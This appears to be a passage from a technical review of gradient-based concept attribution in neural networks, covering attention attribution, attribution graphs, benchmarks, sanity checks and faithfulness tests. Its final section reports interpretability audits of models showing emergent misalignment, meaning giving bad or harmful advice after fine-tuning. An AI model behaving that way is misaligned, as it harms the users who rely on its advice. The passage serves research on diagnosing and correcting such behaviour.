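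You et al. then trained a small image classifier with a simplified form of attention and computed the same function with the attention multiplications in both orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, and neither was noticeably related to the effects of ablation. Ordinary attention has a softmax between its two multiplications, so one can't simply regroup them, and the experiment doesn't show how much the order matters in a standard transformer.

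A second experiment by You and colleagues tested BERT, an older standard transformer, on film reviews. On short reviews, holding the attention weights constant gave scores that had a correlation of 0.52 with the effects of removing single words, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. Most of the improvement came from the middle and late layers. On longer reviews the two methods were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. AttnLRP was slightly better on the short reviews in a test that removes words cumulatively. Passing credit through the attention weights may therefore lower accuracy on balance, at least when the aim is to predict the effects of single ablations.

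### Giving credit to redundant components

GIM, Edin and colleagues' method for handling redundancy inside attention heads, makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant, divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two activations, and recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even.

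A new correction raises the attention temperature to enlarge slopes that are close to zero. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens of value 1, and a third token of value 0 has a matching score 6 lower. The slope of the head's output with respect to the first token's score is only 0.0006, because if that score fell, most of the lost attention would shift to the second token, which has the same value. At temperature 2, the setting that Edin and colleagues used, the third token's weight rises from 0.1% to 2.4%. The slope becomes ten to twenty times larger, depending on whether the code also divides the gradient by the temperature. The slope is no longer negligible, but its size depends partly on a setting that the analyst chose.

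Edin and colleagues tested GIM by cumulatively removing the highest-scoring parts and, separately, the lowest-scoring parts, and measuring how far the output fell in each case. In Llama-3.2 1B, GIM beat the other gradient methods in early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly better in middle and late layers. Scores for input tokens also improved in most of the seven models. Much of that improvement came from the first two changes, and in Qwen-2.5 1.5B the temperature change sometimes made the scores worse. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the gains come from handling redundancy, since a higher temperature also alters the gradient in other ways.

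Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the effects of patching single components and found them worse than the plain gradient's on 12 of 13 tasks. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient's five highest-ranked heads included 46% of the true top five, and GIM's only 24%. This is partly expected, because GIM gives credit to a component that another could replace, while patching that component alone has no effect. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, which averaged over many components instead of the top few, GIM's error was lower than the gradient's (2.6% against 4.4% for attention heads). GIM is therefore a poor choice for predicting the effect of ablating a single important component, but a more sensible one for finding groups of components to ablate together.

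### Attribution graphs

Holding parts of the model constant can also make every step between concepts exactly linear. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model of the time. They trained 30 million sparse features, similar to SAE latents, to replace its feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they held the attention patterns from the original run fixed, along with the normalisation factors. Error nodes add back the difference between the replacement and the real model, like the remainder $r$ in a sum of concepts.

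In this replacement, one feature's direct influence on another is its activation times a constant slope, so gradient times input computes it exactly. An attribution graph shows the strongest of these influences. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the "Texas" features in the real model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

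This exactness applies only to the replacement model. The graph can't explain why a head attended to one token instead of another, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a chain of influences in the graph may not exist in the original model, a problem they call mechanistic unfaithfulness. They therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervention. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

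### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

The methods described so far try to calculate the error, whereas Zhang, Zheng and Wang proposed in October 2026 to measure it on a sample. Their method relies on the errors of many components having the same sign on a single prompt. They sort the components of a layer by the size of their scores, patch a small sample drawn evenly from the whole ranking, and compute the median difference between true effect and score. They add this median to the score of every component they haven't measured, and use the rest of the patching budget on the components with the largest scores.

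With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the correction reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest scores. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14 to 18%. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the highest-scoring components, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

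Adding the same number to every score can't reveal a concept that the gradient missed. A saturated concept with a true effect of 0.8 and a score of 0.01 will still look unimportant after a shift of 0.02. The method improves the estimates of many small effects, but it found hardly more of the ten largest effects than checking the top scores did. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested it on SAE latents. An analyst who uses it on them should leave inactive latents out of the correction, because with a baseline of zero their true effect is zero and any shift would introduce an error.

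A second version estimates each component's typical error from some prompts and uses it to correct the component's average score over many others. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% in two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the measurements came from prompts on which a component had a large score, and its error there wasn't typical. Where the correction helped, it took an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the computation used by the measurements.

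### Choosing a method

These corrections are most useful for choosing which concepts to shortlist and for estimating effects when there are too many to measure. They do not replace ablating the concepts on a shortlist of a few dozen.

| Method | Cost | Suitable use | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | one backward pass for all concepts | first ranking | near-zero scores under saturation and redundancy |
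| Reliability score and one second-order step | about three times the running time | finding doubtful scores; moderate curvature | overshoots over large distances; no help on a flat stretch |
| Several second-order steps | two backward passes per step | large distances to the baseline | mixes in interactions if all concepts share one calculation |
| Integrated gradients, all concepts together | one backward pass per point | dividing up a total; redundant concepts | differs from single ablations; passes through unfamiliar states |
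| Relevance propagation (RelP, AttnLRP) | one backward pass with altered rules | residual stream and feed-forward layers | RelP ignores what directs attention; AttnLRP can depend on the order of multiplication |
| GIM | one backward pass with altered rules | finding redundant groups | often misjudges the most important single components |
| Attribution graph | training a replacement model | tracing steps between concepts | exact only for the replacement; attention unexplained |
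| Correction from exact measurements | one backward pass and a few hundred patches per layer | sizes of many small effects | leaves individual misses in place; unrepresentative samples mislead |
| Ablation | one forward pass per concept | checking a shortlist | shows no effect for a concept that another can replace |

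## Testing the scores against interventions and known behaviour

The error left after a correction depends on the model, the output and the concepts, so anyone who relies on the scores has to test them on the case at hand. Tests that need little computation come first, because ablations waste computing time if the code is faulty or the concepts are no better than random directions.

### Adding up the scores

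Gradient-times-input scores satisfy one exact equation in any model, however nonlinear. With $h^0$ and $r^0$ for the hidden state and the remainder at the baseline,

$$\sum_i s_i + g \cdot (r - r^0) = g \cdot (h - h^0)$$

Both sides are the same dot product, computed once concept by concept and once for the whole hidden state, so they should agree to within rounding error. If they don't, the code may have read the gradient at the wrong layer or summed over different tokens.

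A second comparison, between this total and the actual difference in output $F(h) - F(h^0)$, shows how far the model is from linear. The two should match for integrated gradients with enough points, but often won't for plain gradient times input. Such a gap isn't a bug, but it means the scores can't support statements like "France accounts for 40% of the logit".

Neither comparison tests the concepts themselves. Random directions can pass both, and so can a set of scores in which the remainder accounts for nearly all of the total. Reports should therefore always show the remainder's score next to the total.

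### Randomising the weights

The next test is to replace the weights of the layers after the chosen one with random values and recompute the scores. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2018 for maps of important pixels. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two popular methods reconstruct features of the image instead of explaining the prediction, which is why such checks are needed.

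The earlier layers keep their weights, because otherwise the concept directions would lose their meaning. The concept activations stay the same and only the slopes change. In the "Paris" example, the activations were 5.0 for "English prose", 2.0 for "France" and 0.5 for "cooking". If all the random slopes come from the same bell curve, "English prose" gets the largest absolute score about three quarters of the time, whereas it scores zero in the trained model. The signed scores of the trained and randomised models should be uncorrelated. If the same concept keeps ranking first, its rank probably reflects its activation more than what the later layers do with it.

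This is a low bar. Scores with all their signs reversed would pass, as would almost any score that uses the gradient.

Khakzar and colleagues designed a stricter test for image classifiers. They keep the model fixed and optimise the pixels of two small patches on a background of noise. One patch raises the output for class A, and the other raises the output for class B while leaving class A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is there. An explanation of class A should then give the second patch no credit. Unlike comparing explanations with objects that people have marked in photographs, this test doesn't require anyone to guess which features the model uses. A similar test for concepts could find one whose ablation changes one logit but not another, and check that its scores on the two logits differ accordingly.

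### Random directions and random dictionaries

Even a random direction has some slope. In a hidden state with $d$ dimensions, the slope along a random direction of length 1 has a standard deviation of $|g|/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions and a gradient of length 6.4, that is 0.1. A concept slope of 0.15 is therefore unremarkable, while 1.5 is fifteen standard deviations from zero. Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so a stricter control draws the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

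For an SAE, the control is an entire random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three kinds of control. The first kept the latents' directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder weights, which determine where each latent is active. The third let each direction move from its random starting value, but kept its cosine similarity to that value at 0.8 or higher.

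| Measure | Trained SAEs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the latents, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third control is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length. Still, given these results, a readable label or a successful edit is weak evidence that a dictionary matches the model's own concepts.

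Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A rare concept that mattered to a particular output could easily be missing from an SAE's dictionary.

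To apply this control to attribution, one can repeat the procedure with a frozen SAE of the same size and ablate the ten highest-scoring latents from each dictionary. The trained SAE passes if its scores predict the effects of ablation better than the frozen SAE's scores do, by more than the spread between training runs. Passing doesn't confirm the labels, since a direction that mixes kidney failure with dialysis would also beat a random one.

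### Ablating concepts on new prompts

Scores that pass these checks are worth comparing with ablations. The comparison should use new prompts, because concepts chosen for high scores on one set of prompts tend to do worse on another. It should also include concepts from the middle and bottom of the ranking, because the gradient's most harmful errors occur there. Useful results to report are the share of scores with the right sign, the median ratio of true effect to score, and the rank correlation, calculated separately for the top concepts and the rest. The analyst should decide beforehand what counts as a pass, for example the right sign for 95% of the top fifty concepts and a median ratio between 0.5 and 2.

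Gradient-based scores can match interventions well in one model and poorly in another. In all four language models that Guo and colleagues tested, the scores had the right sign for over 90% of effective ablations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, too low to distinguish from zero. For one type of altered input in π0.5, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

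Attribution scores and patching effects can also disagree because they measure different things. *reward-lens* (2026) studied reward models, which rate the answers of other language models during training. For one pair of answers, the last feed-forward layer of the Skywork model had the highest attribution (5.60) but almost no effect when patched. The first feed-forward layer had the largest patching effect (30.31) and an unremarkable attribution. Attribution here measured only each layer's direct contribution to the final rating, but the first layer acts mostly through later ones. A gradient taken at the first layer would include those indirect effects, though it might still estimate them badly.

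### Bounding the effects that the scores missed

Ablating a sample of low-scoring concepts can't rule out a large effect among the thousands left untested. Kramár and colleagues describe a check that covers them all at once. It sets aside the top-ranked components, which actual patching will test anyway, and patches random subsets of the rest, including each component with probability $p$. For each component, the check compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it, $\bar{i}_+$, with the average effect of those that don't, $\bar{i}_-$. If effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect.

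An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no effect. This one starts from the opposite assumption, that a component has an effect of at least $\theta$, and looks for the smallest $\theta$ that the data can reject:

$$\theta = |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-| + t\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the difference and $t$ depends on the confidence level. Suppose that for one concept the difference is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01 after 400 runs. At 99% confidence, $t$ is about 2.34, so the upper bound on the concept's effect is about 0.043. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and lower the bound to about 0.032. The bound for the whole group is the largest of the individual bounds.

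Kramár and colleagues applied this check to every component outside the top 1,024. On a single pair of prompts, the bound soon settled near the largest effect that the gradient had missed. On a set of many prompts, where the gradient had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they did more runs. With many prompts, the check also takes far less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every prompt.

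The scores pass if the bound is smaller than any effect that would change the conclusion. The bound assumes that effects add up, which is false for redundant concepts, but this failure helps reveal them. If the output is $\min(a + b,\ 1)$ and both activations are 1, ablating $a$ alone has no effect. When random subsets are ablated and each concept is included with probability $p$, $a$ appears to have an effect of $p$, because ablating it lowers the output only if $b$ is also ablated. Setting $p$ to 0.5 therefore makes a redundant pair easy to notice, while a small $p$ gives a better estimate of what each concept does alone.

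### Ablating groups of concepts

Ablating several concepts together and comparing the resulting change with the sum of their scores tests additivity more directly. If the change is smaller than the sum, the scores probably include an interaction more than once, and if it is larger, the concepts may be able to substitute for one another. Groups of concepts with related meanings are the most likely to fail this test, and random groups of the same size show how large a discrepancy to expect. A match is reassuring only if it holds for several groupings, because errors within one group can cancel.

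The largest possible group is the whole hidden state, and its effect is a useful reference for judging the effects of its parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if a hidden state is split into perpendicular parts and each is patched separately, the changes in output sum, to first order, to the change from patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. The linear example included a harmless case of this, where "France" scored 3.0 although the logit was only 2.4, because everything else contributed −0.6.

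A direction's large effect on the output can mislead when training has selected the direction for that effect. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole hidden state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same across fourteen models. The excess came from the objective, not from a cleaner representation of the concept.

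In extreme cases, a patch along a direction can produce the expected output even though the model doesn't use that direction at all. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patches reproduced an output through disconnected and dormant components. For example, suppose the hidden state is $(-1, 0)$ on one prompt and $(1, 0)$ on another, and the output is the second coordinate. Only the first coordinate differs between the prompts, and it tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output. Patching along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ moves the first hidden state to $(0, 1)$, which raises the output from 0 to 1. The gradient-times-input score predicts this change exactly. But replacing the whole hidden state leaves the output at 0, so the difference between the two prompts has no effect through this hidden state. Other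 researchers dispute how to interpret such cases in real models, but patching the whole state can detect them with little extra computation.

### Planted mechanisms

The tests so far compare scores with interventions on a model whose mechanism is unknown. A harder test is whether the scores find a mechanism that researchers built into the model. Hao's hand-built LSTMs were an early example of such models, and *InterpBench* now provides 86 small transformers with known mechanisms.

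For 85 of these models, the researchers start from a short program and assign each of its steps to an attention head or feed-forward layer. During training, they swap the activation of one head or layer between two inputs. If it has a step assigned to it, the model's output has to change as the program's output would if that step's value were swapped; otherwise, the output has to stay the same. They trained the main 16 models until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. The trained models have weights that look like those of ordinary networks, whereas transformers that a compiler builds directly from a program consist mostly of zeros.

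Because the true connections are known, a method can be judged by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true connection higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scores would give 0.5. On the 16 models, a slow search using real interventions did well, and integrated gradients with ten points was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain attribution patching did poorly. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had pushed the models to perfect accuracy. If so, this is another case of saturation.

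A method that fails on these models is unlikely to be reliable on a large one. Passing is weaker evidence about reliability, because the models are tiny and each performs a single task. They also have too few concepts for a meaningful test of SAEs.

### Studied circuits and the MIB benchmark

Ordinary models offer a more realistic test, but the correct answer is less certain. The best-studied circuit is the one for indirect object identification. GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and has to continue with "Mary". Roughly, one group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice, a second passes this information on, and a third raises the logits of all the names except the repeated one. Researchers worked this out by experiment, so if attribution scores disagree with the circuit, either could be wrong.

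*MIB* avoids the need for a reference circuit by testing how well the highest-scoring connections work once matched-prompt values replace all the others. For each reduced model it computes

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers, $N$ the full model, $C$ the reduced model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the reduced model prefers the right answer as strongly as the full one. The benchmark's error averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over many sizes of the reduced model. Another measure averages $f$ itself, and so rewards leaving out parts that work against the right answer. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 6 for the reduced model, then $f$ is 1.25, which improves the second measure but worsens the first.

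The table gives the error for several methods, including two from a competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Dashes mark combinations without a result.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
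| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, input path | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activation path | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Removing connections with unstable signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

The gradient methods easily beat random scores. Surprisingly, real patching does much worse on Qwen-2.5 than its own gradient approximation, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly. One reason may be that it ran on fewer examples because it takes more compute. A more basic reason is that the benchmark replaces many connections at once, and their separate effects may not predict their combined effect. A good result on *MIB* is therefore evidence that the top-ranked parts work well together, but not that the size of each score is right.

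The method in the last row also selects connections more elaborately than by taking the highest scores, so not all of its success is due to removing unstable signs. It did badly on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with an error of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

Whole attention heads and feed-forward layers are much coarser units than concepts, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out. The second half of *MIB* comes closer to concepts. It starts from a guess about an intermediate step, for example that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right option. Researchers choose latents, neurons or learned directions that they think represent this position, and replace their values with those from a question where the right option is in a different position. If the guess and the choice are both right,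 the model should pick the option at the copied position.

On easy science questions in Gemma-2, this worked 76% of the time for directions trained for the purpose, 63% for selected neurons and 54% for selected SAE latents, averaged over layers. In the best layer the figures were 88%, 80% and 70%. A trained mask selected the neurons and latents, so the result is better evidence about the SAEs than about gradient scores. A failure is harder to interpret. For addition, the hypothesis was that models carry the one, but even the trained directions reached only 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1, perhaps because the model adds in some other way.

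### Variation between prompts and between runs

The scores in all these results can change a lot with different prompts. Arad and colleagues describe connections whose scores are positive on some examples and negative on others from the same task. The competition entry that removed these connections used bootstrapping. This method draws many new samples from the available prompts, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average scores for each sample. An analyst can do the same for concepts and report only those whose scores keep the same sign in, say, 95% of the samples.

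Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in larger models and that instruction tuning made little difference. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate three kinds of variation. The first comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind, and their improved version of integrated gradients reduces it considerably. The second comes from rephrasing the prompts. A better estimator wouldn't remove it, because the model itself tends to use different circuits for different templates. The third is a circuit's uneven performance from prompt to prompt. They consider this largely harmless because the worst results often come from how the measure is defined. In a ratio like $f$, for instance, a small denominator turns a minor discrepancy into a huge one.

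A list of top concepts from one template shouldn't be generalised to the whole task without checking other templates. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) suggests that part of such a list will carry over to them. It traced the circuits through which a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, and found that they differed from prompt to prompt but shared a core. The most predictive SAE-like features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The core was weaker for "reasoning", whose circuit is more spread out.

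The analyst's decisions add to the variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight of them, including the baseline, the measure, the size threshold and the wording of the prompts, using only options found in published code. The resulting circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. They therefore contained some information, but far less than a reader would assume from a single published diagram. The study covers only one model and one task.

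Methods that involve training also vary between runs. Arora and colleagues trained their ranking mask with three random seeds. The average result over twelve combinations of model and task barely changed between seeds. But on the hard science questions in Llama-3.1, the first seed scored 2.99 and the other two about 2.25, a gap large enough to change a ranking of methods. Plain gradient scores don't vary between runs for a fixed model and dictionary, but they can change if the SAE is retrained.

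Stability is not accuracy. The mixed "kidney failure" direction has the same wrong slope of 0.8 on every sample of notes.

### Weaknesses of deletion tests

Deletion tests remove concepts in order of their scores and set each removed concept to a baseline value. Using the same baseline as the scores gives those scores an advantage. For example, the three concepts from the discharge note ranked as medication list, full recovery, follow-up appointment against zero, and as full recovery, medication list, follow-up appointment against the average note. The output starts at 7 in every case.

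| Test removes a concept by setting it to | Ranking against zero | Ranking against the average |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 2, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| its average | 6, 4, 8 | 5, 4, 8 |

In each row, the output falls faster for the ranking that uses the same baseline as the test, so someone could make either ranking look more faithful by choosing the test baseline. Running the test with at least one baseline that was not used to compute the scores remedies this.

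Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests. They argue that setting a concept to a constant may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts and may put the model in a state where its behaviour means little. They instead leave the model unchanged, multiply each concept activation by the importance the explanation gives it, add up the products and compare the result with the model's output for every class, not just the predicted one.

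Two earlier measures also compared outputs, but they rebuilt the hidden state from the concept activations and ran the model's own last layer on it, so they never used the stated importances. In the bird example from the discussion of concept bottlenecks, "yellow belly" and "black crown" had activations of 4 and 2 and weights of one half each, giving an output of 3. If an explanation wrongly gave the weights as 1 and 0, rebuilding the hidden state would still produce 3 and miss the error, while the formula, which uses the stated weights, would produce 4.

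Kumar and Ahuja tested measures of faithfulness by making explanations more and more random. Only their own measure consistently rated the randomised explanations as less faithful. It also rated several leading explanation methods for image classifiers as unfaithful, although they had previously looked faithful. But the measure doesn't test the concepts' names, since the bird example has arbitrary labels and still passes with the correct weights. Kumar and Ahuja also worked in the last layer, where a linear formula is appropriate. In an earlier layer, the same formula would penalise correct scores whenever concepts interact.

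### Whether explanations help someone predict the model

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) judges explanations by how well they help a reader predict a model's answers. The reader, who can be a person or a language model, first learns about the task and the concepts that matter overall, then sees examples with the model's predictions and the concepts behind each one. The reader then predicts the model's answers on new examples without explanations, which would give the answers away. The explanations are useful if these predictions are more accurate than those of a reader who saw the same examples without them.

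Language models took the place of human readers because a study with people would have cost far too much at this scale. Almost 25,000 experiments with GPT-4o-mini cost about seven dollars. The models being explained classified short biographies, film reviews and the emotions in tweets. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes activations as sums of parts that are never negative, was the best method overall for finding concepts. Singular value decomposition did better on several standard measures of faithfulness but helped the readers less.

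All the explanations used gradient times input in the penultimate layer, which Fel and colleagues had proved optimal for the last linear step. The experiment therefore compares ways of finding and describing concepts, not ways of scoring them. It also can't detect small errors in the scores, because readers saw each score only as one of four levels of importance. And a wrong explanation can still help readers predict the model's answers. If kidney failure and dialysis nearly always occur together, a reader who believes that the model relies on kidney failure will usually predict its answers correctly even if it relies on dialysis.

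### The impossibility theorem

For some methods, the scores alone can't show how a model's output changes when one feature changes a little, no matter how carefully one computes them. A person refused a loan might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that when an output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

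Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when the model has one behaviour or the other. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which a coin toss also achieves. The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same score. Take a single feature with the value 1 and a baseline of 0. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for each. But raising $x$ slightly raises the first output and lowers the second.

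The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend like this between the input and the baseline. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, so the theorem doesn't cover a model's last linear step or Steerling-8B's split of a logit into concepts. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which gives the right answer for small enough changes, as it does here with slopes of 1 and −1. Gradient times input isn't covered either, because it isn't complete in general, and in this example its scores of 1 and −1 show which way each output moves.

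However, ablating the feature lowers both outputs by 1. For the second model, gradient times input gives the wrong sign for this effect, while integrated gradients gives the exact value. The theorem is therefore less an argument against integrated gradients than against using scores measured from a distant baseline to predict the effects of nearby changes.

Requiring a guarantee to hold for every possible model is a demanding standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on the images. These tests covered only input features in small networks. The mathematics applies equally to concept activations if the later layers are flexible enough, but how often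 the methods perform this badly on language models is an open question.

Direct intervention escapes the theorem because the theorem limits only someone who sees nothing but the scores. Running the model on changed inputs gives new information about it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect that an output depends on a feature, if the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$:

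$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest change to the feature, $\varepsilon$ the smallest effect of interest and $n$ the number of runs. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises steeply for joint changes, and with ten features the same task takes about 20,000. Interventions are therefore practical for a shortlist of single concepts, but not for all their combinations.

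### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues offer a compact standard for deciding whether scores are faithful. It requires the analyst to name a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ in advance, and it has two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set before anyone runs it:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \leq \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ the change implied by the scores. Validity means that training prepared the model for the altered states, as it did for masked tokens in Steerling-8B. Most language models never trained on altered activations, so the closest an analyst can come is to use values that occur in real text.

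Madsen and colleagues add three requirements for a model to count as inherently interpretable. The concepts must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and the concepts together must account for a stated share of the prediction, with the residual reported. A "sports" variable that also carries information about gender can satisfy agreement and validity perfectly and still have an inaccurate description.

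Whether the scores pass the agreement test can depend on which interventions are used. When "France" and "cooking" interacted in the first worked example, the scores matched each single ablation exactly but overstated the joint effect by 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.2, the scores pass if only single ablations are tested but fail if the joint ablation is included.

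## Two audits of misbehaving models that used concept attribution

OpenAI (December 2025) and Guide Labs (March 2026) published audits that used concept attribution to investigate why a model had misbehaved. Both then tried interventions, but neither reported the ablation whose effect the scores estimate. Their results are therefore better evidence of how to change the models than of what caused the original behaviour.

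### How OpenAI scored pairs of completions

OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Researchers picked the SAE latents whose activations had changed most, then steered with them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that this method needs two closely related models and that the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour. Their new method needs only the misbehaving model. They sample several completions of the same prompt, pair one that shows the behaviour ($C$) with one that doesn't ($C'$), and compare the latents' attribution scores.

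Let $h_t$ be the hidden state in a middle layer at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{h}$ the average hidden state over a large set of prompts, and $v_i$ the direction of latent $i$. With $g_t(C)$ for the gradient of the completion's log-probability with respect to $h_t$, the score is

$$s_{i,t}(C) = \big((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot v_i\big)\,\big(g_t(C) \cdot v_i\big)$$

The original formula has a minus sign in front because it uses the loss, which is the negative log-probability. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's, and average the differences over all pairs.

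Both completions follow the same prompt, so $h_t$ is the same for both and only the gradient differs. The difference in scores is therefore

$$\big((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot v_i\big)\,\big((g_t(C) - g_t(C')) \cdot v_i\big)$$

This is a gradient-times-input score for a single target output, $\log P(C) - \log P(C')$. The made-up numbers below show what the pairing does.

| Latent | Projection above average | Slope, bad completion | Slope, good completion | Difference in scores |
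|---|---|---|---|---|
| health question | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| outrage | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| careful advice | −1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

"Health question" makes both completions more likely by the same amount, so its effects cancel. "Careful advice" ranks first because there is less of it than usual, and more of it would have favoured the good completion. A high score can mean that a harmful concept is present or that a helpful one is lacking, and the two cases call for steering in opposite directions. A published ranking should list both factors of the product so that readers can tell which case applies.

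Such shortages can affect a model's behavior. OpenAI's companion post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that one latent's activation fell more than any other's when models learned to give bad advice. Adding its direction back brought the rates of both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1%.

Pairing completions doesn't remove other differences that accompany the behaviour. If the bad completions are also angrier or longer, latents for anger or length can score highly. Length matters most if the loss is summed over tokens, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't specify whether it is. With a summed loss, a latent that adds 0.01 to the log-probability of every token adds 2 to the total for a 200-token completion and 0.5 to the total for a 50-token one, so subtraction leaves a difference of 1.5.

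The formula also covers only the prompt's tokens, so a concept that becomes active partway through the answer gets no score. The scores estimate what made the bad completion so probable relative to the good one. They don't show why one particular sample turned out badly, because the good sample started from the same hidden states and the difference between them came from chance.

Finally, the formula skips the SAE's encoder and projects the hidden state onto each latent's direction, so an inactive latent can be scored for content that another latent with an overlapping direction represents. The top 100 of two million latents may therefore include several near-duplicates. Steering won't reveal the duplication, because latents with similar directions have similar effects on the model.

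The shortcut can also make a latent's label misleading. Researchers label a latent from the texts on which the activation the SAE computes for it is highest, but that activation may be zero on the audited prompts. Running the encoder on those prompts would take very little compute and would show which of the top 100 latents were active.

### What OpenAI's steering tests showed

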